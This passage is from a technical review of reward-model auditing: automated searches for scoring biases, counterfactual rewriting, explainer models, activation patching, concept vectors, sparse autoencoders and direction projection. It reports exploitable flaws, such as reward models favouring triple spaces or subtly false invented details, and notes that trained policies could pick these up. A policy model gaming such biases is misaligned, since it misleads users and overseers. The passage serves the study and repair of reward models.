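| Suggestion to see a mental health professional if distressed | Conspiracy theories | 2.46 to 3.20 | 0.17 to 0.26 |
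| Brief explanations in brackets | The model's consciousness | 1.47 to 2.16 | 0.26 to 0.39 |
| Common mistakes that lead to getting caught | Unethical behaviour | 0.12 to 1.87 | 0.21 to 0.57 |

The ten aren't equally well supported. The last one in the table nearly vanishes with one rewriter, and with another the judge slightly prefers it. The search rounds also used only GPT-5 mini as a rewriter, again to save money, so they probably favoured attributes that benefit from the side effects of its rewrites. On the final test, GPT-5 mini appears to give the largest strength for 12 of the 17 attributes, compared with the five or six expected by chance.

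Ending a response with "Hope this helps!" was among the seven that failed. It raised the score by about 0.9 on Python questions, but the judge's win rate was 0.50. The reward model's clear preference for this ending seems harmless.

The researchers found the triple spaces the most surprising. None of the sampled answers contained them, so they could not have come from the first step. But one answer contained a typo, and the search moved from spelling errors to repeated words, then extra spaces, and finally triple spaces. The team then tested triple spaces on all 20 topics. The strength of the attribute ranged from −3.68 for workplace emails to 2.37 for conspiracy theories. It was clearly positive for 11 topics and clearly negative for seven. The plain average is 0.07, so an audit that mixed the topics would have found almost no effect.

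The effect of list formatting also depends on the prompt. Its strength was 0.02 on 512 prompts drawn from a broad mixture of datasets, and 2.30 on 64 requests for a how-to guide. The second figure need not be a bias, since people may well want numbered steps in a how-to guide. Either way, any statement about what a reward model favours should specify the prompts.

The most worrying result came from an attribute the researchers wrote by hand. The search had turned up the unsourced quotations, which made them suspect a wider preference, so they tested whether the reward model favored specific, subtly false details about an event that never happened. The attribute's strength was 2.52, but the judge preferred the version with the false details only 15.6% of the time. Under a Bradley-Terry model, a score difference of 2.52 means that raters should choose the higher-scoring response 93% of the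 time. For this test, the researchers told the rewriters to preserve the original's approximate length and whether it refused or complied. That makes the bare-refusal explanation less likely here, provided the rewriters obeyed.

Wang and colleagues warn that a trained policy may never pick up some of these biases, because the text involved is too far from anything the reference policy writes. Triple spaces are a good candidate, but invented details are not, since language models already produce them readily.

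### How much the search misses

To find out what the first step misses, the team planted biases of its own. It chose three attributes that a simple text pattern can detect: an opening such as "Sure", section headings, and lists. The test used the same reward model in two roles. In one role, a response with the attribute gained a fixed bonus, and in the other it lost the same amount. The team added random noise to both scores to represent everything else that affects them.

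The language model often proposed the planted attribute even when the noise was much larger than the bonus. How common the attribute was among the sampled answers mattered more than the noise. Detection worked best when many answers had the attribute and many lacked it, and poorly when nearly all or nearly none had it. Each setting had only ten trials, so the exact rates are uncertain. The researchers conclude that they probably haven't missed any obvious and pervasive bias. The test supports this conclusion for common attributes, but it covers only the proposal step and provides little evidence about rare ones.

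Repeated variation should help find rare attributes, as it did with triple spaces. The team compared five rounds of variation with three rounds and with a flat search, which proposes everything at once and keeps the best. (The paper calls the flat search best-of-N, but it selects among hypotheses, not among responses as best-of-n sampling does.) All three versions considered 320 attributes in total. The team scored each version by adding up the strengths of the biases it found, with a discount for any that resembled a stronger one already on the list. Five rounds did best and the flat search did worst. However, the team ran each version only once, on the six topics that yielded anything, and says that firm conclusions would need more runs.

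### Searching for failing examples

The search by Wang and colleagues produces descriptions in words. Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Reward Models Can Improve Themselves*, instead use the reward model itself to find individual responses that it gets wrong. They count two kinds of failure: a good response that scores below the rejected response to the same prompt, and a bad response that scores above the preferred one.

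To produce good responses that the reward model underrates, the method starts from a policy trained to write good responses. At each step, it takes the policy's most probable next tokens and picks the one that gives the unfinished response the lowest score, with an extra term to keep the text fluent. Because every token comes from the policy's shortlist, the finished response should still be good. To produce bad responses that the reward model overrates, the method trains a policy on reversed preferences and picks the tokens that raise the score. A weakness of both procedures is that the reward model has to score unfinished responses, although it was trained on complete ones.

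Pathmanathan and Huang tested the guided method on reward models built from Mistral 7B with two safety datasets. Random edits and prompts based on a list of attributes both found bad responses with high scores, but mostly failed to find good responses with low scores. The guided method found both kinds. They then added corrected examples for 5% of the training pairs and retrained the reward model. The retrained model was, on average, more robust to padding, capital letters, repetition and misspellings, and it kept its accuracy on ordinary pairs.

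This approach suits a developer who wants training data to repair a model. Someone who wants to know what is wrong with the model still has to read the failures and work out what they have in common, which is the harder half of the work. The approach also depends on a language model, Gemini, to check that the "good" responses really are good.

### Training a model to explain the scores

The search by Wang and colleagues starts over for every topic. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, September 2026) trains a language model to explain new score differences directly. The language model receives a prompt and two responses, one of which the reward model scored higher, and writes a few short explanations, such as "uses bullet points or labels for clarity".

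The explainer first learns to imitate explanations written by GPT-4o. It then writes many candidate explanations, and the researchers test each one with two counterfactual pairs. A rewriter adds the feature named in the explanation to the lower-scoring response, which should raise its score, and removes it from the higher-scoring response, which should lower its score. Explanations that pass both tests become the preferred examples for DPO, and those that fail become the rejected ones.

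On 300 new pairs of responses scored by the reward model FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1, 48% of the best explainer's explanations passed both tests, compared with 36% for GPT-4o and 21% for an older method that chooses from a fixed list of attributes. The best explainer's pass rate was 32% before the second stage, so the improvement came from the reward model's feedback.

A pass doesn't guarantee that the explanation is right either. In one published example, the prompt asks why cattle can fly. The lower-scoring response is confused, and one sentence implies that cattle have wings. To test the explanation "directly answers the question before providing additional context", the rewriter put "No—cattle cannot fly" at the front, and the score rose from 0.3 to 3.0. But the new sentence also made the response more accurate, so the increase could be due to directness, correctness or both.

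He and colleagues also used the explainer to look for biases in the reward model RM-Mistral-7B. From 50 pairs of responses, they identified six possible biases: padding, polished wording, repeating the user's own details, straying into related topics, a decisive tone, and precise statements of uncertainty. Another language model judged which explanations were unrelated to quality. Unlike Wang and colleagues, they didn't measure a judge's win rate for each attribute, so these six hypotheses about bias have less support than the ten found in Skywork's model.

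They then trained three reward models on pairs in which the worse response had one of the six features. On RewardHackBench, a test of resistance to superficial tricks, RM-Mistral-7B improved from 70.2% to 78.7%. Training on the same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2%, so about 70% of the gain came from extra data of any kind. For the smallest of the three, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-1.7B, the total gain was one percentage point.

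### A language model in place of people

The main objection to the automated search is that it defines a bias using Claude Sonnet 4.5's judgments, while the search is meant to find preferences that people don't share. Wang and colleagues answer that asking people is expensive and that the model's judgments broadly match human values. They also print randomly chosen pairs for five of the attributes, so readers can check that the rewritten versions are worse. They argue that if the faults are that plain, any capable judge should reach the same verdict.

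This is convincing for triple spaces and invented quotations, where hardly anyone would need a survey. It is much less convincing for brief explanations in brackets, which some readers would welcome, or for the suggestion to see a mental health professional, which could seem kind or condescending. Both passed the researchers' own check for undesirable attributes, but that check relied on the judgement of a very small group.

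The search can also miss biases that the judge shares with the reward model. If both prefer an attribute, the judge's win rate for it will be above 0.5 and the search will discard it. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compared preference models with the majority vote of three people per example, and found the models skewed towards length, structure, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy. If the judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, has any of these biases, the search will tend to miss them, however many rounds it runs.

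Having people check the attributes that the search kept would weed out the false alarms with modest effort. If people judged 100 pairs, a win rate near 0.16 would have a margin of error of about seven percentage points, which is precise enough to confirm or reject the result on false details. Finding the biases that the judge shares with the reward model would take more work, because people would also have to rate a sample of the attributes that the search discarded.

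## Reading how the score is computed inside the network

Counterfactual pairs show that an invented quotation or a run of triple spaces raises a reward model's score, but not which parts of the network produce the increase. Anyone with the weights can look for those parts. Some of this work is exact arithmetic, because a reward model's last step is a linear function, and the rest requires experiments on the network. The software that Nadaf released with a preprint in April 2026 does both, and its results for Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 and ArmoRM are a good test of how far to trust each approach.

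### The score as a sum

Both models process text in 32 layers, and each layer has two components. The attention component brings in information from earlier tokens, and the multilayer perceptron (MLP) then transforms the result at each token separately. Each component computes a vector and adds it to the hidden state without overwriting what is already there. After the last layer, the hidden state at the last token is therefore a sum of 65 vectors:

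h = e + a₁ + m₁ + a₂ + m₂ + … + a₃₂ + m₃₂.

Here e is the vector that represents the last token at the start, and aₗ and mₗ are the vectors that the attention component and the MLP of layer l added. The score is w·h + b, and multiplying out the sum gives

score = w·e + Σ (w·aₗ + w·mₗ) + b.

Each product is one component's attribution, the number of points that the arithmetic assigns to it.

Llama models have one more step, which complicates the formula. Just before the scoring head, the network divides h by its overall size s (the root mean square of its entries) and multiplies each entry by a learned factor. Folding these factors into w gives a slightly different vector, w′, and the exact sum is

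score = [w′·e + Σ (w′·aₗ + w′·mₗ)] / s + b.

Nadaf leaves this normalization out of the attributions. That is harmless only if s is the same for both responses in a pair and the learned factors are all alike. Otherwise, some of the gap between the two scores comes from the difference in s and is not attributed to any component. A simple check is to add b to the sum of the attributions and compare the total with the model's actual score.

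ArmoRM has no single reward direction, but it has an exact one for each prompt. The code in its model card, *Absolute-Rating Multi-Objective Reward Model (ArmoRM)* by Wang, Xiong and colleagues, computes the score as a weighted sum of 19 outputs, with coefficients that depend only on the prompt. Combining the 19 weight vectors with the same coefficients gives the reward direction for that prompt. Nadaf used a plain average instead, which gives verbosity a positive weight, while verbosity's coefficient in the model card's worked example is −0.11. The ArmoRM figures below therefore describe a rough approximation of its score.

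### Following the preference through the layers

The running sum also exists after every earlier layer, so a researcher can apply the scoring head there as well:

score after layer l = w·hₗ + b.

This adapts the logit lens, an older technique that applies a language model's output layer to its intermediate hidden states. For each preference pair, Nadaf calculated the difference between the two responses' projected scores after each layer and recorded how far through the network this difference first reached half its final value. The test used 200 RewardBench pairs each for helpfulness, safety and correctness, and 95 for verbosity.

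| Kind of pair | Skywork, mean depth (standard deviation) | ArmoRM, mean depth (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.90 (0.13) | 0.73 (0.26) |
| Safety | 0.90 (0.11) | 0.78 (0.22) |
| Correctness | 0.91 (0.11) | 0.64 (0.34) |
| Verbosity | 0.93 (0.06) | 0.68 (0.24) |

A depth of 0.90 corresponds to about layer 29 of 32. Nadaf interprets the Skywork figures as a sign that a single preference mechanism forms near the output, and the more varied ArmoRM figures as an effect of that model's many objectives.

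The method is not enough to support either interpretation. The vector w is trained to work on the last hidden state, and earlier layers need not use the same direction. By layer 15, Skywork could already represent that one response is wrong, but along a different direction, and convert that information into points only at layer 29. The projection would show nothing until then. Training a separate linear classifier on each layer's hidden states to predict the preferred response would show at which layer the information becomes available, which may be much earlier than the projection suggests.

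Another weakness of the ArmoRM figures is that, on correctness pairs, the final difference along the averaged direction had a mean of only 0.02. If the projected difference fluctuates from layer to layer, it can easily cross half of such a small value by chance, and the measure counts the first crossing even if the difference then shrinks again. Such chance crossings would produce both the lower averages and the larger spread.

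Nadaf also compared the shapes of the two models' curves and found correlations of 0.81 to 0.85, but used only one pair of each kind. Two curves that start near zero and end high will correlate well whatever happens in between.

### Attribution against patching

In both models, the last MLP had one of the ten largest attributions for at least 192 of the 200 pairs of each kind. In Skywork, the MLPs just before it ranked in the top ten nearly as often.

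A component can have a large attribution even if the score doesn't depend on it. Researchers test for that dependence with activation patching, which *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* (2026) describes as three runs of the network. The clean run processes one input and the corrupted run processes another. The third run repeats the clean run, but with one component's activity taken from the corrupted run. Any change in the output from the clean run is the effect of that replacement.

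An invented reward model with three components shows how the two methods can disagree. An early detector adds a signal if the response is correct, but along a direction orthogonal to w. If the signal is present, a middle component adds 3 points along w, and a late backup then brings the score up to 4. The preferred response is correct and scores 3 + 1 = 4, while the rejected response is wrong and scores 0.

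| Component | Attribution | Points lost by patching the preferred run | Points gained by patching the rejected run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early detector | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Middle component | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Late backup | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Attribution gives the early detector no points, yet removing its signal eliminates the whole preference. The middle component gets the most points, but removing its contribution from the preferred run doesn't reduce the preference because the backup compensates. Patching the preferred run therefore ranks the components in the reverse order of attribution. Patching in the other direction gives a third set of numbers because it tests whether a component is sufficient to create the preference, not whether it is necessary. The attributions add up to the score gap of 4, but the patching effects don't, so they can't be read as shares of the score.

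Nadaf found a similar conflict in the real models. On one helpfulness pair, Skywork's last three MLPs had the largest attributions (5.60, 1.90 and 0.91 points) but patching effects near zero. The largest patching effects came from the first two MLPs (30.31 and 11.53) and the first attention component (6.09). On a correctness pair, attention components in the middle layers had the largest effects.

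Nadaf compared the methods' rankings of all 64 components using the Spearman rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings match and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The Skywork correlations were −0.445 for helpfulness, −0.255 for correctness and −0.067 for safety, with a mean of −0.256. The ArmoRM correlations, in the same order, were −0.282, 0.125 and 0.075, with a mean of −0.027. Two of the six values are therefore positive, although the software's documentation, also by Nadaf, describes the correlations as never positive. That description does hold for both means.

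These numbers come from a preprint by a single author, and each correlation rests on one preference pair, the first in its category. The reported p-values treat the 64 components as the sample, so even the smallest one (0.0002) applies only to the pair it was computed on. Patching every component for one pair takes about 30 minutes on a single processor, so a proper estimate from 30 pairs would take only about 15 hours.

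There are also signs that the patching itself went wrong. In the invented model, attribution and patching agree on the late backup because nothing after it can compensate. The same should hold for Skywork's last MLP, whose output goes only to the normalization and the scoring head. If its attribution of 5.60 is the difference between the two responses, replacing its activity at the last token should change the score by roughly that much. Nadaf explains the near-zero effects of late MLPs by parallel paths that compensate, but the last MLP has no later components that could do so.

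A likelier explanation is how the software handles sequences of different lengths. It copies activity position by position and stops at the end of the shorter sequence. If the rejected response is shorter, the last token of the preferred response keeps its original activity. The head uses only that token, so in that case patching the last MLP doesn't change the score. Another possibility is that 5.60 is the MLP's contribution to one response's score, and that contribution may be similar for both responses.

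The early layers have the opposite problem. Replacing the entire preferred response with the rejected one would typically lower Skywork's score by 6.4 points, the average gap on helpfulness pairs. An effect of 30.31 is nearly five times that, so the patched run probably scored far below either response. The first MLP mostly processes individual tokens, and swapping its output position by position mixes the words of two unrelated sentences. A low score for that mixture doesn't reveal much about why the model preferred one response. The software can check for patched activity outside the normal range, but this experiment didn't use that check.

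Pairs of texts that differ in a single word and have the same number of tokens would avoid both problems, because every position would have a counterpart. Until someone repeats the comparison on such pairs, the negative correlation is weak evidence about reward models. Even without that correlation, the invented example shows that attribution can't replace an intervention.

### Concept vectors and a test that repeats itself

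A single component can do many things, so some researchers look for directions in the hidden state that correspond to a concept. Nadaf took pairs of examples with and without a quality such as formality, subtracted one hidden state from the other, averaged the differences and scaled the result to length 1. The cosine between this concept vector, v, and w measures how closely their directions match. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016 in magnitude, so even small values can be meaningful.

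Nadaf then added multiples of v to the hidden state, from −2v to 2v, and measured the slope, which is how much the score changed per unit added. This dose-response test is meant to provide causal evidence beyond the cosine. The last column below divides the slope by the cosine.

| Concept | Cosine with w, Skywork | Slope | Slope ÷ cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 0.340 | 1.002 | 2.95 |
| Verbosity | 0.323 | 0.911 | 2.82 |
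| Helpfulness | 0.290 | 0.847 | 2.92 |
| Formality | 0.287 | 0.825 | 2.87 |
| Confidence | 0.261 | 0.766 | 2.93 |
| Hedging | 0.245 | 0.711 | 2.90 |

The ratio hardly varies, and the reason is simple if the vector went in at the last layer. Ignoring the normalization, the new score is

w·(h + αv) + b = old score + α(w·v) = old score + α × ‖w‖ × cosine,

where ‖w‖ is the length of w. The slope is then the cosine multiplied by a constant that is the same for every concept. The preprint doesn't give the layer for these results, but the software adds the vector at the final layer unless told otherwise. Had the vector gone in halfway through the network, the later layers would have transformed each concept in their own way, and such a steady ratio would be surprising.

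So the dose-response test almost certainly adds no information beyond the cosine. Any vector with a cosine of 0.34 would produce the same straight line at the final layer, even one made of random numbers. Nadaf nevertheless takes the straight lines as a strong sign that the model represents agreement as a linear direction. A more informative test would add the concept vector at a middle layer and compare its effect with the effects of random vectors of the same length and of actual counterfactual pairs.

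For ArmoRM, the ratio varies from about 0.05 to 0.10. This variation doesn't make the test valid, because the cosine uses the average of the 19 weight vectors, while the score uses coefficients that change with the prompt.

The cosines are also puzzling, because confidence and hedging are near opposites, yet both vectors point towards a higher Skywork score with almost the same cosine. Perhaps the examples with the named quality were also longer or more complete than their counterparts, so that all six vectors share a component that has little to do with their names. Nadaf also reports, based on two test pairs, that Skywork penalizes flattery, and concludes that it rewards substantive agreement but not flattering agreement. Six vectors with doubtful labels can't support such a fine distinction. The labels matter in practice because anyone repairing a reward model by removing a direction,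 as Fein, Lamparth and colleagues propose in *One Bias After Another*, has to know what else that direction represents.

### Sparse autoencoders

Concept vectors require someone to name the concept first. A sparse autoencoder is a small additional network that finds directions without labels. It learns to rebuild a hidden state from a large dictionary of directions while using only a few at a time:

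h ≈ c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …,

where dᵢ is a direction in the dictionary, c is a constant vector, and fᵢ, the activity of feature i, is zero for most features on any given text. Researchers then look at the texts on which a feature is most active and try to describe what they have in common. At the last layer, feature i contributes about fᵢ(w·dᵢ) to the score, again leaving aside normalization. A feature with an activity of 4 and a w·dᵢ of −0.5 would lower it by 2 points. At earlier layers, the product misses everything that later layers do with the feature, so measuring its full effect means removing it and running the rest of the network again.

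In *Early Experiments in Reward Model Interpretation*, Marks, Abdullah and colleagues tried the method on Pythia models with only 70 and 410 million parameters. An informal 2024 study applied it to a preference model with about seven billion parameters, built on the language model GPT-J and trained on Anthropic's public preference data. The study used dictionaries of 32,000 features at each of six layers and, from about 155,000 preference pairs, the 2,000 with the largest score gaps.

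Removing all 32,000 features one at a time would have taken too long, so the study first used attribution patching, which estimates the effect of each removal from the gradient of the score. It then removed the 300 features with the largest estimated effects. Attribution patching assumes that the score changes linearly, so it can miss a feature with a strong nonlinear effect. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) proposes a second-order correction for such errors.

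Several of the features were crude. One was active on "I don't know", and removing it raised the score of one response from 4.79 to 6.02. Others lowered the score for repeated text or web addresses, though removing the five strongest features for web addresses left much of the penalty. Adding "Thank you. No problem!" to the answer that Paris is the capital of France raised the score considerably. Removing the four features active on those words cancelled the whole increase for one wording of the answer, but only part of it for another.

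Commenters on the study doubted that these examples show much about how the model normally scores responses. The model may score the responses it was trained on more sensibly and rely on crude cues only when a text is unlike any of them. The author agreed that this was the most likely explanation for the "Thank you" result, because the assistant in the training data apparently never used the phrase that way. Other commenters blamed the model itself, which was weak and trained on inconsistent data.

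Another commenter asked whether the method works better than reading the highest-scoring responses, guessing what they share and editing a response to test the guess. The study did not make this comparison. Its author suggested a narrower use, checking edits for side effects, which would help with the rewriting problem described earlier. For example, an edit meant to shorten a response may also remove its final full stop, and the list of features that changed would show this.

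Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, worked with newer models and a single topic. They trained reward models from Llama 3.2, with one and three billion parameters, on about 102,000 safety preference pairs. They then trained a dictionary of 16,384 features on hidden states three quarters of the way through the network, with 64 features active at a time. To find the features related to safety, they added up each feature's activity over the preferred responses (H⁺) and the rejected ones (H⁻) and computed

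contrast = (H⁺ − H⁻) / (H⁺ + H⁻ + C),

where C is the average of H⁺ + H⁻ over all features and keeps rarely active features from getting extreme values. GPT-4o then rated the highest-ranked features for relevance to safety, and the 32 that received the top rating formed the final set.

The top-ranked feature had a contrast of 0.59, meaning it was at least 3.9 times as active on the preferred responses as on the rejected ones. GPT-4o described it as content that engages in or promotes harmful, explicit or discriminatory material, which is odd for a feature that is mostly active on the safer responses. A refusal that names the harm might activate it, but then the description is wrong on the most important point, since a refusal doesn't engage in or promote that harm.

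To test the features, Shi and colleagues used them to select training data. They ranked the preference pairs by the activity of the 32 features, reversed the labels of those that showed the strongest preference for safety, and trained new reward models on the altered data. For the smaller model, they compared this with reversing random pairs and reversing the pairs with the largest score gaps.

| Labels reversed (5% of pairs) | Accuracy on safety | Accuracy on chat |
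|---|---|---|
| None | 92.3% | 89.4% |
| Random pairs | 92.8% | 84.1% |
| Largest score gaps | 77.7% | 57.5% |
| Strongest safety features | 71.8% | 91.3% |

The features identified safety pairs well, since accuracy on safety fell by about 20 points while accuracy on chat held steady. Removing the 4% of pairs with the lowest feature-based scores raised safety accuracy from 92.3% to 94.2% for the smaller model and from 94.9% to 96.5% for the larger one.

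This is evidence about the data more than the scoring. Shi and colleagues never removed a feature from a trained reward model to see whether the model's score changed, and a feature could distinguish safe from unsafe responses perfectly without affecting the score. An ordinary text classifier for refusals might also have selected much the same pairs, but they didn't try one.

*Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) builds the autoencoder into the reward model. The head then computes the score directly from the feature activities, so each feature's contribution to the score can be calculated exactly. The descriptions of the features still need checking, and the method produces a new reward model, so it can't be used to study an existing one. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, list general weaknesses of autoencoders, including duplicated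 features, single concepts split across several features, and dictionaries that change with the random seed. An auditor who relies on one feature should therefore train a second dictionary with a different seed and check that the feature reappears.

### Do ArmoRM's labels mean what they say?

ArmoRM has 19 named outputs, such as honesty, verbosity and safety. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* describes each one as a human-interpretable objective, trained on ratings for that quality. An informal, unreviewed audit tested whether each output on its own predicts which of two responses people preferred. It reported that only one of the 19 did so on Anthropic's preference data, compared with 17 on RewardBench and 18 on HelpSteer2, a set of responses that people rated for five separate qualities.

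The contrast is real but smaller than it looks from these counts. The audit's stated threshold was 65% accuracy, but with 800 pairs, anything over about 54% is distinguishable from guessing. At least four outputs exceeded that lower level on the Anthropic data. On HelpSteer2, the audit counted outputs as successes even when their accuracy was as low as 58%, so it can't have used the 65% threshold there.

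Some of the labels may also be wrong. The audit reports results for engagement, relevance, depth and harmlessness, but the model card lists none of these, and the last five entries in its list all concern computer code. Readability, the only output that passed on the Anthropic data, is listed there as code readability. The results for the five HelpSteer qualities are safer to rely on because those names match. The last column uses pairs that differ clearly in the named quality and by at most one rating point in each of the others.

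| Output | Anthropic data | HelpSteer2, overall preference | HelpSteer2, targeted pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 42.9% | 65.2% | 67.0% |
| Correctness | 44.5% | 64.3% | 64.5% |
| Coherence | 46.9% | 63.7% | 67.1% |
| Complexity | 38.0% | 60.5% | 85.7% |
| Verbosity | 39.0% | 57.8% | 95.0% |

Agreement with people's overall preferences is the wrong test of a label. An output that measured verbosity perfectly would score only 39% on a dataset where people chose the less wordy response 61% of the time. On the targeted pairs, the verbosity output scored the wordier response higher 95% of the time, which is strong evidence that its label fits. The evidence for the complexity label is also good, though it comes from only 35 pairs.

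The helpfulness result on the Anthropic data looks worse, but the selection of pairs may explain it. The dataset combines pairs judged on helpfulness with pairs judged on harmlessness, and the audit used the first 800. If the file lists the harmlessness pairs first, people were choosing the safer response in all 800, and the safer response is often the less helpful one.

HelpSteer2 isn't a fully independent test either, although the audit describes it as one. ArmoRM learned these five outputs from the original HelpSteer, which rates the same five qualities. The high accuracies show that the labels carry over to new responses rated in the same way, but not that they would match another group's idea of helpfulness.

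Even accurate labels don't make the outputs independent. In the audit, the helpfulness and correctness outputs had a rank correlation of 0.94, and 25 of the 171 possible pairs exceeded 0.7. Yet the weight vectors were nearly at right angles, and the overlap between them explained only 28% of the variation in these correlations. The two findings are compatible, because the covariance of two outputs with weight vectors w₁ and w₂ is

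w₁ᵀ Σ w₂,

where Σ describes how the entries of the hidden state vary together. If responses that are more correct also tend to be more helpful, the hidden state moves along both directions at once and both outputs rise. A low cosine between two weight vectors is therefore no guarantee that training a policy on one output will leave the other unchanged.

The labels also don't explain why ArmoRM gave a particular total score. In the model card's example, the user asks for synonyms of "beautiful", and the output with the largest coefficient is labeled "code complexity". The output is unlikely to be measuring that on such a prompt.

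## Testing whether a bias can be removed as one direction

To test whether a bias depends on a concept vector, a researcher can remove the vector from the hidden state and score the response again. This is more direct than measuring the cosine between the vector and the reward direction w, which can't show that dependence. Fein and colleagues (ICML 2026) measured five kinds of bias in five reward models and examined which biases this removal would fix. If a bias disappears and the model's other judgements stay the same, a developer can repair the model without retraining it.

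### How the projection works

The procedure starts with a difference-of-means probe, which is much the same thing as Nadaf's concept vectors. If μ₊ and μ₋ are the average last hidden states of responses with and without the attribute, the probe is their difference, scaled to length 1:

p = (μ₊ − μ₋) / ‖μ₊ − μ₋‖.

To score a response without this direction, subtract the part of its hidden state that lies along p:

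h′ = h − α(p·h)p, and new score = w·h′ + b.

A strength α of 1 removes the direction completely, and Fein and colleagues used that value in all but one of their experiments. For attributes that need several probes, such as one for each position in a list of answers, they first made the probes perpendicular to one another.

Suppose that each hidden state has two entries, and that w = (1, −2) and b = 0. The average hidden state is (4, 1) for concise correct answers and (7, 5) for verbose correct answers. The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so p = (0.6, 0.8). For the average verbose answer, p·h = 0.6 × 7 + 0.8 × 5 = 8.2. Subtracting 8.2p leaves (2.08, −1.56), and the new score is 2.08 + 3.12 = 5.2.

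| Response | Hidden state | p·h | Original score | Score at α = 1 | Score at α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise, correct | (4, 1) | 3.2 | 2 | 5.2 | 8.4 |
| Verbose, correct | (7, 5) | 8.2 | −3 | 5.2 | 13.4 |
| Incorrect | (2, 1) | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 | 4.0 |

Verbosity originally lowers the score by 5 points, which puts the verbose correct answer below the incorrect one. At α = 1 this penalty is gone, and at α = 2 verbosity raises the score by 5 points. The concise answer's lead over the incorrect one also grows from 2 to 3.2 at α = 1, because those two answers differ along p as well. This side effect is welcome here, but with other numbers the lead would have shrunk.

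Rearranging the formula gives

new score = [w − α(w·p)p]·h + b,

so removing a direction from every hidden state is the same as editing w once. It also follows that the average score gap between the two sets of examples becomes 1 − α times what it was. At α = 1 the gap is zero for any attribute whatsoever, even one that raises some scores and lowers others. A zero average on the examples behind the probe is therefore no evidence that the bias is a single direction. The evidence has to come from new examples and from what else changes.

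### Length, hedging and position

Four of the five reward models are recent. Three are Skywork-Reward-V2 models, built on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 0.6B, and the fourth is the Allen Institute's model, also built on Llama 3.1 8B. The fifth is a 2023 OpenAssistant model built on DeBERTa, an older language model. Most tests used questions with checkable answers from four datasets, including GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) and MMLU (57 subjects). Building a probe took about 500 questions for most datasets.

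For the length test, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote a correct and an incorrect answer to each maths question, averaging 171 and 184 words respectively. It then expanded the correct answers to an average of 477 words. Fein and colleagues counted how often each reward model scored the correct answer above the incorrect one. For hedging, they put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of the correct answer and measured how much accuracy fell across all four datasets.

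| Reward model | Accuracy, concise correct answer | Accuracy, verbose correct answer | Verbose, after projection | Points lost by hedging | Points lost after projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 46.6% | 9.4 | −3.6 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 75.9% | 30.6 | −1.5 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 81.4% | 23.1 | 1.8 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 75.5% | 22.6 | 0.5 |
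| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 69.8% | 27.1 | 0.8 |

The DeBERTa model does no better than guessing when the answers are similar in length, so its 83.7% reflects a preference for long answers. The four newer models penalize verbosity. Fein and colleagues attribute this to developers overcorrecting when they curated training data to remove the older preference. Some penalty is reasonable, since few people want a 477-word answer to a grade-school problem, but it shouldn't be large enough for a wrong answer to outscore a correct one. The projection closed most of the gap for three of the newer models and made no significant difference for Skywork-Llama-8B.

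On the broader prompts of RewardBench 2, projecting out the same probe cut the DeBERTa model's correlation between length and score from 0.61 to 0.07. The newer models' scores also rose with length on these prompts, with correlations between 0.27 and 0.47, but the projection raised these slightly (from 0.37 to 0.44 for AllenAI-Llama-8B). The correlations don't necessarily show a bias, since longer responses may simply be better on these prompts. The projection raised them because the probe came from maths answers, where the newer models penalize length, so removing it shifts scores towards longer responses everywhere. No single edit can correct a preference that changes sign from topic to topic, as the one for triple spaces did.

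Hedging a correct answer lowered accuracy by 22.6 percentage points on average, and the projection removed nearly all of that loss. But by the researchers' own standard, a direct correct answer should score at least as high as a hedged correct one, and the projection made Skywork-Llama-8B worse at this. On maths questions it answered correctly, it chose the direct version 100% of the time before the projection and only 60% afterwards. A projection strength below 1 might have been a better compromise.

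The hedging probe did carry over to other text. On RewardBench 2 it changed the preferred response in 257 cases. GPT-5.1 rated the uncertainty expressed in each response on a ten-point scale, and the newly preferred responses averaged 3.3, compared with 2.4 for the ones they replaced.

To measure position bias, Fein and colleagues moved the correct answer between options A and D. They summarize the resulting deviations in accuracy as 2 to 28%, but their detailed results range from a standard deviation of 0.8 points for Skywork-Llama-8B on MMLU to 27.7 for the DeBERTa model on maths. The projection reduced the DeBERTa model's deviation on maths to 4.3 points. In the newer models, it never reduced the deviation by more than three points on any dataset, so the evidence that position bias can be removed comes mostly from DeBERTa, the oldest model.

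### Confidence labels and the strength of removal

In the one experiment that varied α, the researchers added "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to each correct answer and recorded which label the reward model scored highest. They calculated the rank correlation between that label and whether the model had picked the right answer on its own. A well-calibrated model would favour "high" mainly on questions it gets right.

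| Reward model | Original | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.182 | 0.328 | 0.386 | 0.008 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.068 | 0.069 | 0.146 | 0.000 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.271 | 0.332 | 0.102 | 0.055 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.350 | 0.353 | 0.129 | −0.005 |
| DeBERTa | 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.035 | 0.037 |

Removing the direction completely (strength 1) doubled the correlation for Skywork-Qwen-8B and made it the best-calibrated of the five models. At strength 1.5, the correlation almost disappeared. A strength above 1 reverses the original preference, so the model may pick the same label nearly every time, which would make the label uninformative.

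For the two Llama-based models, complete removal destroyed most of their original calibration. Their preference for one label over another evidently carried information about correctness, which the projection removed along with the bias. A developer therefore has to find the right strength for each model using questions with known answers, then confirm it on new questions. Skywork-Llama-8B's best result, 0.353, is within the margin of error of its original 0.350.

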